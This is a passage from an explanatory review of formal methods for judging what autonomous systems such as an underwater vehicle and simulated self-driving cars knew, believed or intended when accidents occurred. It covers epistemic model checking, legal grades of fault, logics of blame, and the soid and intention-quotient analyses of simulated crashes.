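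Bollig proves a general rule behind the last column: if an agent with perfect recall knows a fact, it will always know that the fact was true at some point. If the agent cannot distinguish a history from the actual one now, it could not distinguish them earlier either, and the fact held in every history it could not rule out then. The rule covers only the past, so if a whale had caused the echo, the submarine would know at step 1 that something had been ahead, but not that it was still there.

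MCMAS works with the current local state only, so the mission-control result leaves open whether the node's earlier states would have revealed which fault had occurred. However, the modeller can put into the local state whatever the real software stores. *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (2024) describes this reduction for agents with a bounded memory.

An investigator establishing what a system knew at the time should model the memory the system actually had. Modeling it with perfect recall instead shows whether the readings would have been enough if the designers had kept them all. If the submarine knows about the rock under perfect recall but not with its actual memory, the sensor delivered the information and the software discarded it. Uber's software did something similar in Tempe when it dropped Elaine Herzberg's earlier track each time it reclassified her.

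### What memory costs

The checker can model perfect recall without storing ever longer histories by keeping an *information set*, the set of states that the agent considers possible. After each step, the checker replaces the states in the set with all their possible successors and removes any that do not fit the new observation. In the example, the set starts as {rock, no rock}, shrinks to {rock} after the echo, and stays {rock} when the reading goes blank. *Changing Observations in Epistemic Temporal Logic* (2018) extends the method to agents whose powers of observation change during a run.

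The difficulty is the number of possible information sets, which can reach 2ⁿ in a model with n states. *The Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (2019) constructs an enlarged model in which each state also records every agent's information set. With a agents, this model can have n × 2ᵃⁿ states. The junction model would grow from 8 states to as many as 2,048 for one agent and 524,288 for two. For the submarine, with perfect recall for a single node, the upper limit is a number with about 14 billion digits. Algorithms avoid building the whole enlarged model at once, but they still need a lot of computing resources in the worst case.

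The 2024 article gives the amount of computation needed to check the kind of branching-time formula that Ezekiel and colleagues used, for models that list every state explicitly.

| What agents remember | Worst-case cost of checking |
|---|---|
| Current local state | polynomial time |
| Current local state and a clock | at most polynomial space, probably more than polynomial time |
| Everything, with no agent's knowledge nested inside another's | polynomial space |
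| Everything, with one agent's knowledge nested inside another's | exponential space, and one more exponential for each further alternation between agents |
| Everything, with common knowledge in the formula | undecidable |

Polynomial space means that the memory required grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, although the running time may still grow exponentially. A formula is nested if it states, for example, that the timer knows that the echosounder knows something. A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

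None of the formulas that Ezekiel and colleagues print nests one agent's knowledge inside another's, so under perfect recall they would have been in the third row of the table. Checking some nested formulas also takes less computation than the table suggests. In *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall*, Cohen and Lomuscio identify two restricted classes, which they call positive and negative, for which the complexity is at most polynomial or exponential in the size of the system, however deep the nesting.

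Symbolic methods made the submarine study feasible. MCMAS encodes states as combinations of yes-or-no variables instead of listing them one by one. It represents a set of states as a *binary decision diagram*, a flow chart that tests the variables in a fixed order and ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". For example, a full decision tree for the set of states in which a is true or both b and c are has eight endpoints, but the diagram needs only three tests, because once a is true the other variables make no difference. The checker can perform all three steps of the procedure for K directly on such diagrams. For Autosub6000 it needed about 203 megabytes, or roughly one bit for every 29 reachable states. How much memory this saves depends on the order of the variables, and finding the best order is a hard computational problem.

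Investigators have few tools to choose from. The latest public release of MCMAS is version 1.3.0. The other main checker is MCK, from the University of New South Wales (UNSW), which dates from 2003 according to the *MCK 1.1.0 User Manual* (UNSW, 2014). MCK supports all three memory assumptions in the table above, as well as a form of perfect recall in which agents do not notice steps that leave their observations unchanged. UNSW describes MCK as a testbed, and both checkers are probably best thought of as research tools.

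### Knowing of a risk without noticing it

Two features of K limit what it can show about an unsafe act. One is that whatever an agent knows, in the sense of K, must be true, so K cannot distinguish a false belief from no belief. Suppose the sonar fails before it ever returns an echo, and the submarine runs into a rock. We would naturally say that the submarine wrongly believed the way was clear. With K, we can say only that it did not know there was a rock, which would be equally true of a submarine with no sonar at all.

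Realistic sensors make this worse. If the model allows the sonar to return a false echo at any step, every sequence of readings is compatible with open water, so the submarine never knows about a rock, even after a hundred echoes in a row. An investigator who used K as the standard for knowing about a danger would have to conclude that no system with fallible sensors ever knew about one. The Autosub6000 results avoid this problem because they concern the echosounder's knowledge of whether it has detected an object, and none of the nine faults that Ezekiel and colleagues describe is a false detection.

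The other feature is logical omniscience, which means that an agent knows every consequence of its information and everything that is true throughout the model. If the submarine can never surface from its working depth in less than an hour, the node that counts retreats knows this too.

Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden studied an extension of the dining cryptographers' protocol in which several people can broadcast anonymous messages and may interfere with one another. Using MCK with perfect recall, they worked out exactly when a participant knows that a collision has occurred. The conditions were surprisingly complicated, and participants could detect collisions in situations that, as far as the two researchers knew, nobody had noticed before. Participants in those situations had "known" about the collisions in the informational sense, although even specialists had not drawn the conclusion.

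If K holds for a risk, the agent had enough information to establish the risk, but it may not have used that information. By this standard, the blinded car at the junction knew about the van, a verdict most people would find too harsh.

Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden's method can find such cases before an accident. The programmer writes a variable that should be true exactly when the agent knows a certain fact, and the model checker tests whether the two always agree at the point where the program uses the variable. If the agent knows the fact but the variable is false, the program fails to use its data. If the variable is true but the agent does not know the fact, the program treats an uncertain fact as certain. In both cases the checker returns a run in which the mismatch occurs, which the programmer can use to correct the code.

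*Formal Methods for Automated Diagnosis of Autosub 6000*, by Ernits, Dearden and Pebody, reports on a separate project to build a fault-diagnosis system for the same submarine, based on an engine originally developed for aerospace. The builders of such a system can use a proof about K to establish whether a diagnosis is possible from the available data, but the engine still has to compute the diagnosis.

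If an agent with perfect recall does not know about a danger, and the model is accurate, then no program with the same sensors could have been certain of it. This would help a programmer blamed for a crash, although better software might still have provided a strong suspicion. For example, mission control would not know that the battery was low even if a low battery caused 99 out of every 100 early terminations. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden similarly note that a sender in their protocol may be unable to be sure that a message got through, yet have good reason to think it highly probable.

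### Three possible repairs

Logicians have proposed several ways to bring K closer to what people mean by belief, including ranking states by *plausibility*. An agent then believes a fact if that fact holds in the most plausible of the states it cannot tell apart from the actual one. If a working sonar is ranked as more plausible than a broken one, a submarine that gets a blank reading believes there is no rock, even if there is one. The resulting operator can therefore express a false belief, which K cannot. But if the software contains no ranking, the investigator has to choose one, and a different choice would give the same submarine a different belief.

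*Awareness logic*, which Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern introduced in the 1980s, deals with omniscience. Each agent has a set of statements it is aware of, and it has *explicit knowledge* of a fact only if it knows the fact and is aware of it. Lomuscio and Penczek list explicit knowledge among the extensions MCMAS supports.

Whether the blinded car knew that the junction was occupied depends on what awareness means. The program contains the statement "junction occupied" because one of its rules tests for it. If that is enough for awareness, the car explicitly knew that the junction was occupied, and the harsh verdict stands. If awareness requires the program to have derived the statement by that moment, the car did not know, which seems right. But to apply this stricter test, the investigator has to find out what the program had derived, and could then answer the question from the belief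 base without using K.

The third repair replaces certainty with probability, and it looks the most useful for fallible sensors. Suppose that there is a rock ahead on 1% of approaches. At each step the sonar returns an echo with probability 0.9 if there is a rock and 0.05 if there is not, independently of earlier steps. After one echo, the probability of a rock is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15.

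After two echoes in a row it is 0.77, and after three it is 0.98. In all three cases, K evaluates to "does not know". Memory also matters, because the value never exceeds 0.15 for a submarine that keeps only its latest reading.

Automatic checking becomes harder with probabilities. *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic* (van der Meyden and Patra, 2015) shows that, under perfect recall, the problem is undecidable once formulas contain temporal operators with unlimited reach, such as "always". This is a serious obstacle to proving before deployment that a submarine never sails on when a rock is probable. It matters much less after an accident, when the investigator has one finite sequence of readings and can do the calculation above. The investigator must still decide what probability counts as knowing about the rock. The submarine knew from the third echo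 if the threshold is 95%, or from the second if it is 75%.

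## Defining when an agent acts with knowledge of a risk

Criminal lawyers have long had to decide how aware of a danger someone must be to count as knowing about it. The *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that many US states have drawn on, defines four grades of fault in section 2.02. For a harmful result, they are roughly as follows:

- A person acts *purposely* if causing the harm is their conscious object.
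- They act *knowingly* if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause the harm.
- They act *recklessly* if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the harm.
- They act *negligently* if they should be aware of such a risk but are not.

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. If a law requires one grade, proof of a more serious grade is enough. Under strict liability, the person's state of mind doesn't matter.

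The grade can differ between parts of the same event. A driver who sees a van in the junction but expects it to clear in time knows that the junction is occupied, and is at most reckless about the collision.

### Conditions a verifier could check

To apply these grades to a program, a verifier has to replace words such as "conscious" with conditions on the program's state and its options. One possible translation is:

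| Grade | What the agent did | Belief about the chance of harm | Safer action | Information at hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | acted in order to cause the harm | no minimum | not part of the definition | not part of the definition |
| Knowledge | took the harmful action | harm practically certain | not part of the definition | not part of the definition |
| Recklessness | took the risky action | risk substantial | available at a cost that did not justify the risk | sets the standard of care |
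| Negligence | took the risky action | none needed | available at a cost that did not justify the risk | enough to infer the risk, or to show that a check was needed |

Knowledge and recklessness require awareness, so the verifier has to find a stored belief. Informational knowledge is too broad a standard, as the case of the blinded car showed. Purpose also requires a goal. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) points out that an investigator can read a BDI agent's intentions in its code.

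Negligence concerns what the agent could have concluded, so informational knowledge is enough, preferably the version with probabilities. The Code gives no numbers for "substantial" or "practically certain". Suppose the submarine would hit any rock ahead of it. Sailing on might be reckless after one echo, when the probability of a rock is 0.15, and knowing after three, when it is 0.98. But this is true only if the software calculated and stored those probabilities; otherwise, the same echoes support negligence at most.

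### Knowing what one is doing

Broersen (2009) translated some of these grades into logic in *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'*. "Stit" stands for "sees to it that". An agent sees to it that something is true if its present choice guarantees this at the next step, whatever other agents do. It does so knowingly if it has informational knowledge that its choice guarantees this. Broersen defines "knowingly", "recklessly" and a grade in between, which the table applies to a car that enters the junction.

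| Condition for fault | It knows a van is there and cannot move | It knows a van is there but may drive off | It has no information about a van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowingly: it knows that its action guarantees a collision | met | not met | not met |
| In between: it knows that its action does not guarantee safety | met | met | not met |
| Recklessly: it does not know that its action guarantees safety | met | met | met |

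In the last column, the car does not know that entering the junction fails to guarantee safety, because the junction may be empty and entering would then be safe.

The condition for recklessness is too broad, because a car that has no evidence of a van also meets it. Adding "and it knows that it does not know" would not narrow the condition, because in Broersen's logic an agent that does not know something always knows that it does not know it. The logic therefore does not distinguish a driver who worries about a van behind the bend from one who has never thought of it. Under the Code, the first may be reckless, but the second is negligent at most. The verifier needs a stored belief to tell them apart.

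Broersen illustrates the problem with a train passenger who unknowingly carries a deadly disease and infects the person in the next seat. Broersen argues that this is not a guilty act, because the passenger did not know what they were doing. Yet the passenger meets the condition for recklessness, since they did not know that sitting there was safe.

Broersen leaves out purpose because the logic has no goals. Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, later added intentions to a logic of this kind. Broersen also groups negligence with strict liability, which loses a useful distinction, because informational knowledge can separate an agent that failed to use its data from one that had none.

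### Knowing how to prevent the harm

In *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, Naumov and Tao (2018) count an agent as blamable for an outcome only if the agent could have prevented it and knew how. For example, a car and a truck with failed brakes are approaching an intersection. If the truck is slow, the car can escape only by accelerating, and if the truck is fast, only by slowing down. The car's driver does not know the truck's speed. She slows down, the truck turns out to be slow, and they collide. Naumov and Tao do not count her as blamable, because she did not know that accelerating would have prevented the crash. A self-driving car that had received the truck's exact speed by radio would be blamable.

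This definition of blame requires that the harm occurred and that some available action would have prevented it in every starting state the agent could not tell apart from the actual one. It does not require the agent to have foreseen the harm. If waiting at the junction always prevents a collision, a car that drives in and hits a van is blamable even if nothing suggested that a van was there. The logic can also express the condition that the car knew driving in would lead to a collision, so an investigator could add that requirement.

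*Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) extends this approach to groups and to sequences of events. A group is responsible if, at some point in the history, it had a strategy to avoid the harm given what it knew, and no smaller part of the group had one. In the paper's example, four leaders each put a pill in a king's wine. Two pills contain 1 and 3 grams of poison, and the other two contain 3 and 5 grams of antidote. Each gram of antidote neutralises a gram of poison, but a surplus of 4 grams of either is fatal. The king dies because the four pills leave a surplus of 4 grams of antidote. No leader alone could have ensured the king's survival, but several groups could have, such as the two leaders with the antidote.

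Their formal definition is weaker than this description. It requires each agent to choose the same action in situations it cannot tell apart, but the strategy has to succeed only from the actual situation. The driver in the truck example could have followed the rule "always accelerate", which would have worked on this occasion, so she counts as responsible under the definition. A definition that matched the phrase "given their knowledge" would require the strategy to succeed in every situation the agents consider possible. The verdicts on the hard cases in this section assume this stricter version.

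*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) contains a similar counterexample, in which a coalition could have prevented an event in either of two states, but one member would not have known which action to choose.

### Degrees of blame

Other theories use probabilities. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the agent's action. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. The degree of *blame* is the responsibility the agent should have expected before acting, averaged over the situations it considered possible. If one of ten marksmen has a live bullet and none of them knows who, each has blame 1/10 for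 the prisoner's death, although only one of them caused it.

This definition leaves out alternative actions and intentions, as Chockler and Halpern acknowledge. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add both. To calculate the blame for action a, they compare it with each alternative a′:

blame = [P(harm if a) − P(harm if a′)] × [N − extra cost of a′] / N

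They use the alternative that gives the highest value, and count a negative difference in either bracket as zero. N is a number larger than the cost of any action, and the larger it is, the less the extra cost of an alternative reduces the blame. Suppose that a car's chance of a collision is 0.2 if it drives in and 0 if it waits, that waiting costs 1 unit more, and that N is 10. The blame for driving in is 0.2 × 9/10 = 0.18. If the only alternative were to steer into a ditch at an extra cost of 8, the blame would be 0.04. This measure is close to the Code's idea of an unjustifiable risk.

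Their definition of intention is also counterfactual. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if, had that outcome been fixed in advance, some other action would have been at least as good for the agent. A person who diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track to save five people does not intend to kill the man standing there, because they would have pulled the lever even if he were going to survive.

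Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, drop the requirement that harm must occur for an agent to be responsible, as the law does for offences such as reckless driving. In one example, a patient has a 60% chance of dying, and an adviser can choose among three treatments that reduce it to 55%, 30% or 10%. No treatment is certain to save the patient, so the adviser would not be responsible under a theory that requires a sure way to prevent the harm. The paper proposes two notions of responsibility, one for not choosing the safest option and one for increasing the existing risk. An adviser who picks the 30% treatment is responsible under the first notion but not the second.

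The first notion is too strict for a car on a motorway, which could always reduce its risk to zero by parking. The second would excuse a car that could easily have lowered a high risk but left it unchanged. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid both problems by including costs.

### Four hard cases

Four versions of the truck crash show how much the theories differ. In each, the truck is moving slowly, and the car slows down and hits it. Without information about the truck's speed, the car treats slow and fast as equally likely.

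- **No safer option.** The car is on ice and will hit the truck whatever it does. It has stored this fact.
- **Avoided check.** The car switched off its radio earlier, so it missed the message with the truck's speed.
- **Two modules.** The receiver module recorded the speed, but the driving module, which chose to slow down, never got it.
- **Idle belief.** The driving module stored "slowing down will cause a crash", but no rule reads this entry. Its only rule is to slow down for flashing lights.

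| Theory | No safer option | Avoided check | Two modules | Idle belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broersen, "knowingly" | yes | no | no | yes |
| Naumov and Tao | no | no | only as a pair | yes |
| Yazdanpanah and colleagues | only if it could have avoided the ice | yes | only as a pair, if the receiver could have sent the speed | yes |
| Chockler and Halpern | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

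The degrees are for slowing down, using the probabilities that the driving module's own data support and equal costs for both actions.

Even with no safer option, the car meets Broersen's condition because it knows that its action guarantees a collision. But Broersen also discusses a requirement that the agent could have done otherwise, which would clear the car. It would also clear a man who is thrown off a building and knows he will kill someone when he lands. Similarly, liability under the Code requires a voluntary act or a failure to do something the person was physically able to do.

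Under the other theories, blame is zero because no alternative would have changed the outcome. An agent with zero blame can still have intended the outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a poisoner who intended his victim's death but has zero blame for it because the victim was certain to die another way.

If the car avoids the check by switching off its radio, it escapes blame under Naumov and Tao's definition, because it no longer knows which action would prevent the crash. Yazdanpanah and colleagues' definition also covers the moment before the car switched off the radio, when it could still be sure of preventing the crash by listening and then choosing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula assigns zero blame for slowing down, because accelerating looked just as dangerous, but 0.5 for switching off the radio.

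Both degrees for slowing down rise to 1 if the investigator uses the probabilities the car should have had. Chockler and Halpern discuss this choice of probabilities with the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without checking the patient's blood pressure. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue for using the probabilities the agent should have had in cases where a doctor was too lazy to read the warnings or a drunk driver underestimated the danger.

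Under the Code's special rule for knowledge of a fact, a person who is aware of a high probability that the fact is true counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it is false. A car that stores a 90% probability that the junction is occupied, skips the radar check and drives in therefore counts as knowing that the junction is occupied. A 50% chance that the truck is slow is probably too low for this rule but could support recklessness.

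The exception creates a loophole for programs that store "clear" by default, as the rescue robot did for squares where it saw nobody. A verifier should not count such a default as a belief.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test of intention can help establish why the car did not check. If the car would have left its radio on with a guaranteed arrival time, it switched the radio off to avoid a delay. If it would still have switched the radio off to save power, avoiding a delay was not the reason.

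In the two-module case, neither module meets Broersen's definition, which requires the same agent to have the knowledge and take the action. Naumov and Tao pool what the members of a group know, so the two modules are blamable together. Gladyshev and colleagues' formula requires every member to know that the joint action would prevent the harm, which the driving module did not know. For Yazdanpanah and colleagues, each module has to act on its own information, so the verdict depends on whether the receiver could have passed on the speed in time.

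The last of these tests is the most useful to an investigator because it identifies the missing connection. Modeled as one agent, the car knew that slowing down would cause a crash, but the module that made the choice had no access to that belief. Recklessness requires that access, so this case is closer to negligence, probably by whoever designed the connection.

**Idle belief.** All five theories assign fault when the car records the danger but no rule reads the entry, just as they would if the car had weighed the danger and gone ahead. K and the probabilities describe what information an agent has, not how it uses it. The Code also requires only awareness, and a driver who sees a danger but carries on out of habit is still aware of it. However, the driver's awareness could have led to a different choice. The car's entry could not, so it is a log entry rather than a stored belief that the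 program consults.

For knowledge and recklessness, the verifier should therefore also require that changing the entry would change the program's action in at least one situation. If the code is available, the investigator can start by searching it for rules that read the entry. Otherwise, the investigator has to infer whether the entry affects the action from how the system behaves in altered situations.

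### Whether the terms apply to machines

Judson and colleagues largely accept that a program has no mind, which many people would take to mean that it cannot know, intend or disregard anything. They compare present systems to "fancy toasters" that make decisions on behalf of whoever controls them. But they argue that investigators can assess a program the same way a court assesses a human defendant. A court cannot replay a defendant's thoughts, so it finds that someone acted purposely if the facts show behaviour consistent with a purpose. Such a finding about a program bears on the responsibility of the company or person that released it. They add that how the law should use the finding is a question of policy.

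Inferring a state of mind from conduct is riskier with a program than with a person, because courts can rely on people being broadly alike. If a driver brakes for a van and then accelerates into it, the driver almost certainly saw it. A program might do the same because of two unrelated rules, neither of which involves a belief about the van. However, an investigator can often read a program's code and rerun it under different conditions, which no court can do with a driver.

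A finding about the car also does not determine how culpable its maker is. The Code applies to people and, where relevant, to corporations. If engineers knew that no rule read the danger entry and released the car anyway, their grade of fault would depend on what they themselves were aware of.

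## Two simulated car crashes judged from behaviour

A *counterfactual query* is a question about what an agent would have done if a specified part of its situation had been different. In 2023, two teams with several members in common used such queries to examine simulated crashes in which the cars had no belief base to inspect. Judson and colleagues analysed a car's program without modelling the road, while Cano Córdoba and colleagues modelled the whole scene, including the chance that a pedestrian would step out. Both teams mainly wanted to know whether the car had intended the crash, which is hard to separate from what it believed.

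### Turning a driving program into a formula

In the first crash, a car entered the junction without the right of way, apparently because the other car was signalling a right turn. Judson and colleagues investigated it with soid, a tool they built. The investigator starts from the log and picks the moment when the car decided to enter. The log contains the program's inputs at that moment, such as the other car's perceived position and signal.

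soid then analyses the program by *symbolic execution*. Any input the investigator leaves open becomes a symbol instead of a number. When the program reaches an "if" that could go either way, the run splits in two, and each branch keeps a list of the conditions that lead to it. A very small driving program shows the result:

```
needed = 5
if signal == RIGHT:       needed = 1
if distance >= needed:    move = 1
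else:                     move = 0
```

The inputs are the other car's signal and its distance in metres. There are four paths through the program:

| Path | Signal | Distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | at least 1 | move |
| 2 | right | less than 1 | wait |
| 3 | not right | at least 5 | move |
| 4 | not right | less than 5 | wait |

Joining the four rows with "or" gives a formula that describes everything the program can do. An *SMT solver* is a program that finds values satisfying a formula or proves that none exist. soid uses one called Z3, which can handle numbers as the computer stores them, including rounding.

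A query combines a scenario with a behaviour. Suppose the log shows a right-turn signal and a distance of 3 metres.

- A *did* query fixes every input at its logged value. Did the program decide to move? Only path 1 fits, so the answer is yes.
- A *might* query asks whether the behaviour occurs in at least one situation within a range. With a left-turn signal and a distance between 2 and 8 metres, might the car have waited? Yes, and the solver returns an example, such as 4 metres.
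- A *would* query asks whether the behaviour occurs in every situation within the range. Would the car have waited at all distances between 2 and 8 metres? No, and the solver returns a counterexample, such as 6 metres.

In might and would queries, soid excludes the situation that actually occurred, so that it cannot settle the answer.

soid also keeps the car's surroundings fixed after the chosen moment. It therefore establishes what the car would have decided, not what would have happened next, and this is why it needs no model of other drivers. The investigator can even pose a situation that could not have developed from the seconds before. The answers are proofs, provided that the program is deterministic and that the code and log really come from the car that crashed.

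### Three cars and two questions

Judson and colleagues trained three versions of the car by Q-learning, a method that uses rewards to learn how good each action is in each situation. The "standard" car was rewarded for speed but heavily penalised for crashing. The "impatient" car was rewarded only for speed. The "pathological" car earned 500 points for a crash and only 50 for completing its journey. All three drove into the junction, and a "did" query confirmed that each had decided to do so.

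Two counterfactual questions should distinguish a reasonable car, a reckless one and one that seeks crashes. The first is whether a different turn signal could have led the car to wait. The second is whether the car would have waited if it had arrived first and the other car had not signalled a turn. Judson and colleagues expect the answers (yes, no) from the reasonable car, (no, no) from the reckless one and (no, yes) from the one that seeks crashes, which might wait in the second case to lure the other car into its path.

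In the benchmark, the second question became whether our car might ever wait when the other car's position could vary over a range and the signal remained free.

| Car | Might another signal have made it wait? | Arrived first, no turn signal: would it wait? (expected) | Any signal, range of positions: might it wait? (benchmark) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | yes | no | yes |
| Impatient | no | no | no |
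| Pathological | no | yes | yes |

The standard car's "yes" in the last column follows from its "yes" in the first, because the wider range includes all the situations in the first query. The benchmark therefore could not have produced the expected "no". The tool still distinguishes the three cars, since each has a different pair of answers. But the results do not show that the standard car would drive on where the pathological one waits to cause a crash. To test that, an investigator would have to hold the signal fixed, place the other car so that the car under investigation arrives first, and repeat the query.

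Most queries took under 20 seconds on a workstation:

| Query | Paths | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Did the car decide to move? | 1 | about 4 s |
| Any signal | 3 | about 8 s |
| Any signal, with an irrelevant third car in the scene | 3 | about 17 s |
| Any signal, range of positions | 19 | 139 to 280 s |

A range of positions is slow to check because position is a floating-point number, and most of the extra time goes into symbolic execution. Judson and colleagues concede that this could limit practical use, since it is natural to ask about such ranges when studying learned systems. They also report that would and might queries took almost the same time, which is true for the signals but not for the impatient car with a range of positions, where "would it always move?" took 220 seconds and "might it ever not move?" took 139. The answer to one settles the other, so an investigator needs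 to run only one.

### What the answers establish

The first question is more useful for judging belief. The standard car drove in, just as it would have if it had seen the other car turn off, but at least one other signal would have made it wait. This is good evidence that it falsely believed, in the functional sense, that the other car would turn. The impatient car would have driven in whatever the signal, so the query gives no reason to think it had any belief about the turn.

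The pathological car is harder to judge. Judson and colleagues describe it as a car that seeks crashes but drives on if it sees no opportunity for one. They point out that its reason for entering the junction could be stated in the same words as the reasonable car's: driving straight on would probably not cause a crash, so it would bring the car closer to its goal. If so, this car seeks crashes in general but did not expect this one. Finding that it acted purposely, in the legal sense, would require evidence that it was trying to cause this particular collision. soid has no model of what other drivers do, so it cannot provide the car's own estimate of the chance of a collision.

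The pair (no, no) doesn't prove recklessness either. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues note in their 2024 paper on the tool *soid* that an emergency might justify driving in as fast as possible. They also offer a "defensive" driving model, which does not crash in the same scenario. That comparison matters for judging whether entering the junction was reasonable at all, which we assume if we call a model that enters it "standard".

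### The learned part of the program

The three cars run the same C code and differ only in the trained decision model it calls. Symbolic execution analyses the code and the model together, so a proof also accounts for errors in how the code prepares the model's inputs.

In a second example, Judson and colleagues trained a decision tree to classify people's risk of diabetes from data including body mass index. The program around the tree is written for kilograms and metres but receives pounds and inches, so it calculates an index about 700 times too small. The tree then classifies a high-risk person as low-risk. An analysis of the tree alone would find nothing wrong, because the tree works correctly on the number it receives.

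The investigator used soid to check whether any other weight would have led to a high-risk result, and it found in four seconds that one would. The 2024 paper concludes that this establishes the missing unit conversion as a contributing factor, which seems too strong, because a correct program would also classify a heavier person as high-risk. The example weight the solver returns is probably a better clue, since the faulty program should need an absurdly large weight to give a high-risk result. The most direct test would be to enter the same person's height and weight in metric units and see whether the classification changes.

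### The pedestrian collision

In the second case, a car hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk on a slippery street where a parked truck blocked the view. Cano Córdoba and colleagues model the scene as a *Markov decision process*, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The street is 60 metres long. The car travels at up to 5 metres per second and can brake, accelerate or coast, and the pedestrian moves one metre at a time or stands still. The model has about 120,000 states and 400,000 transitions. The car's *policy* assigns one action to each state.

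For any state, a probabilistic model checker can calculate three chances of an eventual collision: the lowest that any permitted policy could achieve, the highest, and the chance under the car's own policy. Two measures follow:

scope of agency = highest − lowest

intention quotient = (actual − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

If the lowest possible chance of a collision is 0.1, the highest 0.9 and the actual one 0.7, the scope of agency is 0.8 and the intention quotient is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The car could greatly influence whether it crashed, and its policy was three quarters of the way from the safest to the most dangerous. On sheet ice the three chances might be 0.90, 0.92 and 0.915. The quotient is again 0.75, but the scope of agency is only 0.02, so the quotient means very little.

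For a sequence of states, the scope of agency is a plain average, while the quotient is an average weighted by agency. Suppose the car has a quotient of 0.75 in a state with agency 0.8, then brakes late, with a quotient of 0.25 in a state with agency 0.2. The weighted quotient is 0.65, whereas a plain average would be 0.5, so braking when the car can no longer achieve much does little to clear it.

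The comparison leaves out policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. Otherwise the safest policy might be to park, and normal driving would look dangerous in comparison.

### From an inconclusive result to a verdict

Cano Córdoba and colleagues count a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence that the car aimed at the collision, and one of at most 0.25 as evidence that it did not. Both conclusions also require a scope of agency of at least 0.5. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis that develops the method further, calls these thresholds "reasonable arbitrary choices" and suggests stricter ones for criminal cases than for civil ones.

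The actual sequence had a quotient of 0.73 and a scope of agency of 0.18, so the result was inconclusive. The team then generated similar sequences by varying the length and slipperiness of the icy stretch, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there. The method adds these sequences in batches of five until there is enough evidence to judge whether there was intent, or until it reaches a limit.

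| Sequences, including the actual one | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 | not given |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 53 s |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 147 s |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 227 s |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 318 s |

With 21 sequences, the method concludes that there is evidence of intent. The quotient rose only moderately. The method could reach this verdict mainly because the new sequences gave the car more influence, for example by removing the truck or shortening the ice. The scope of agency in the actual sequence is still 0.18, however many others the investigator adds. The extra evidence is about how the car would behave in similar scenes, so it supports a claim about the car's policy better than a claim about what the car was doing when it hit this pedestrian. Much the same was true of the pathological car at the junction.

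The team also ran two other cars through the same scenario. The thesis explains how Cano Córdoba designed them:

| Car | Sequences used | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives to the end of the street and hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | evidence of intent |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | not enough evidence |
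| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | evidence of no intent |

The ranking matches the design, which is encouraging, but the test is modest because Cano Córdoba wrote both the cars and the crash by hand. Cano Córdoba says that proper validation would compare the measure with people's judgements of the same cars, which was beyond the scope of the thesis.

The definition of a collision is also too broad. Both the paper and the thesis define it as the car and the pedestrian being within 5 metres of each other along the street *or* within 5 metres across it, so a car 50 metres away but in line with the pedestrian would count. "Or" is probably a misprint for "and", but even then the probabilities are of coming within 5 metres, not of contact.

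Mid-range quotients are hard to interpret. Cano Córdoba suggests that they indicate recklessness or negligence, because a hostile driver waits until the pedestrian is vulnerable, while a reckless one takes no notice of them. But according to the thesis, an agent that does pursue a goal may also fall short of the best policy for it because its training stopped early, it has other goals, or it learned in a slightly inaccurate model of the world. A badly trained hostile car could therefore also score 0.53. A car that was merely in a hurry could, in turn, get a high quotient if a pedestrian walked out without looking, because driving fast may then be close to the best way to hit them.

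### What each method needs

Judson and colleagues describe the second method as resting on stronger modelling assumptions than their own method, soid. But it can measure how much the car's choices changed the chance of harm, which soid cannot.

| | soid | Intention quotient |
|---|---|---|
| The car | its program code | its policy, as an action for every relevant state |
| The world | no model | a model with accurate probabilities |
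| The crash | the program's inputs at one moment | the sequence of states that led to the collision |
| Altered situations | chosen by the investigator | chosen by an expert or generated within set ranges |
| Result | yes or no, often with an example | two numbers to compare with thresholds |

An accurate model of the world is hard to build because its probabilities have to cover how pedestrians behave, how a car brakes on ice and anything else that affects the chance of a collision. Cano Córdoba and colleagues have some hope that realistic simulators will help, but say that no accurate model exists for many cases. They also treat other people as part of the environment, so the model represents the pedestrian's decisions only as probabilities.

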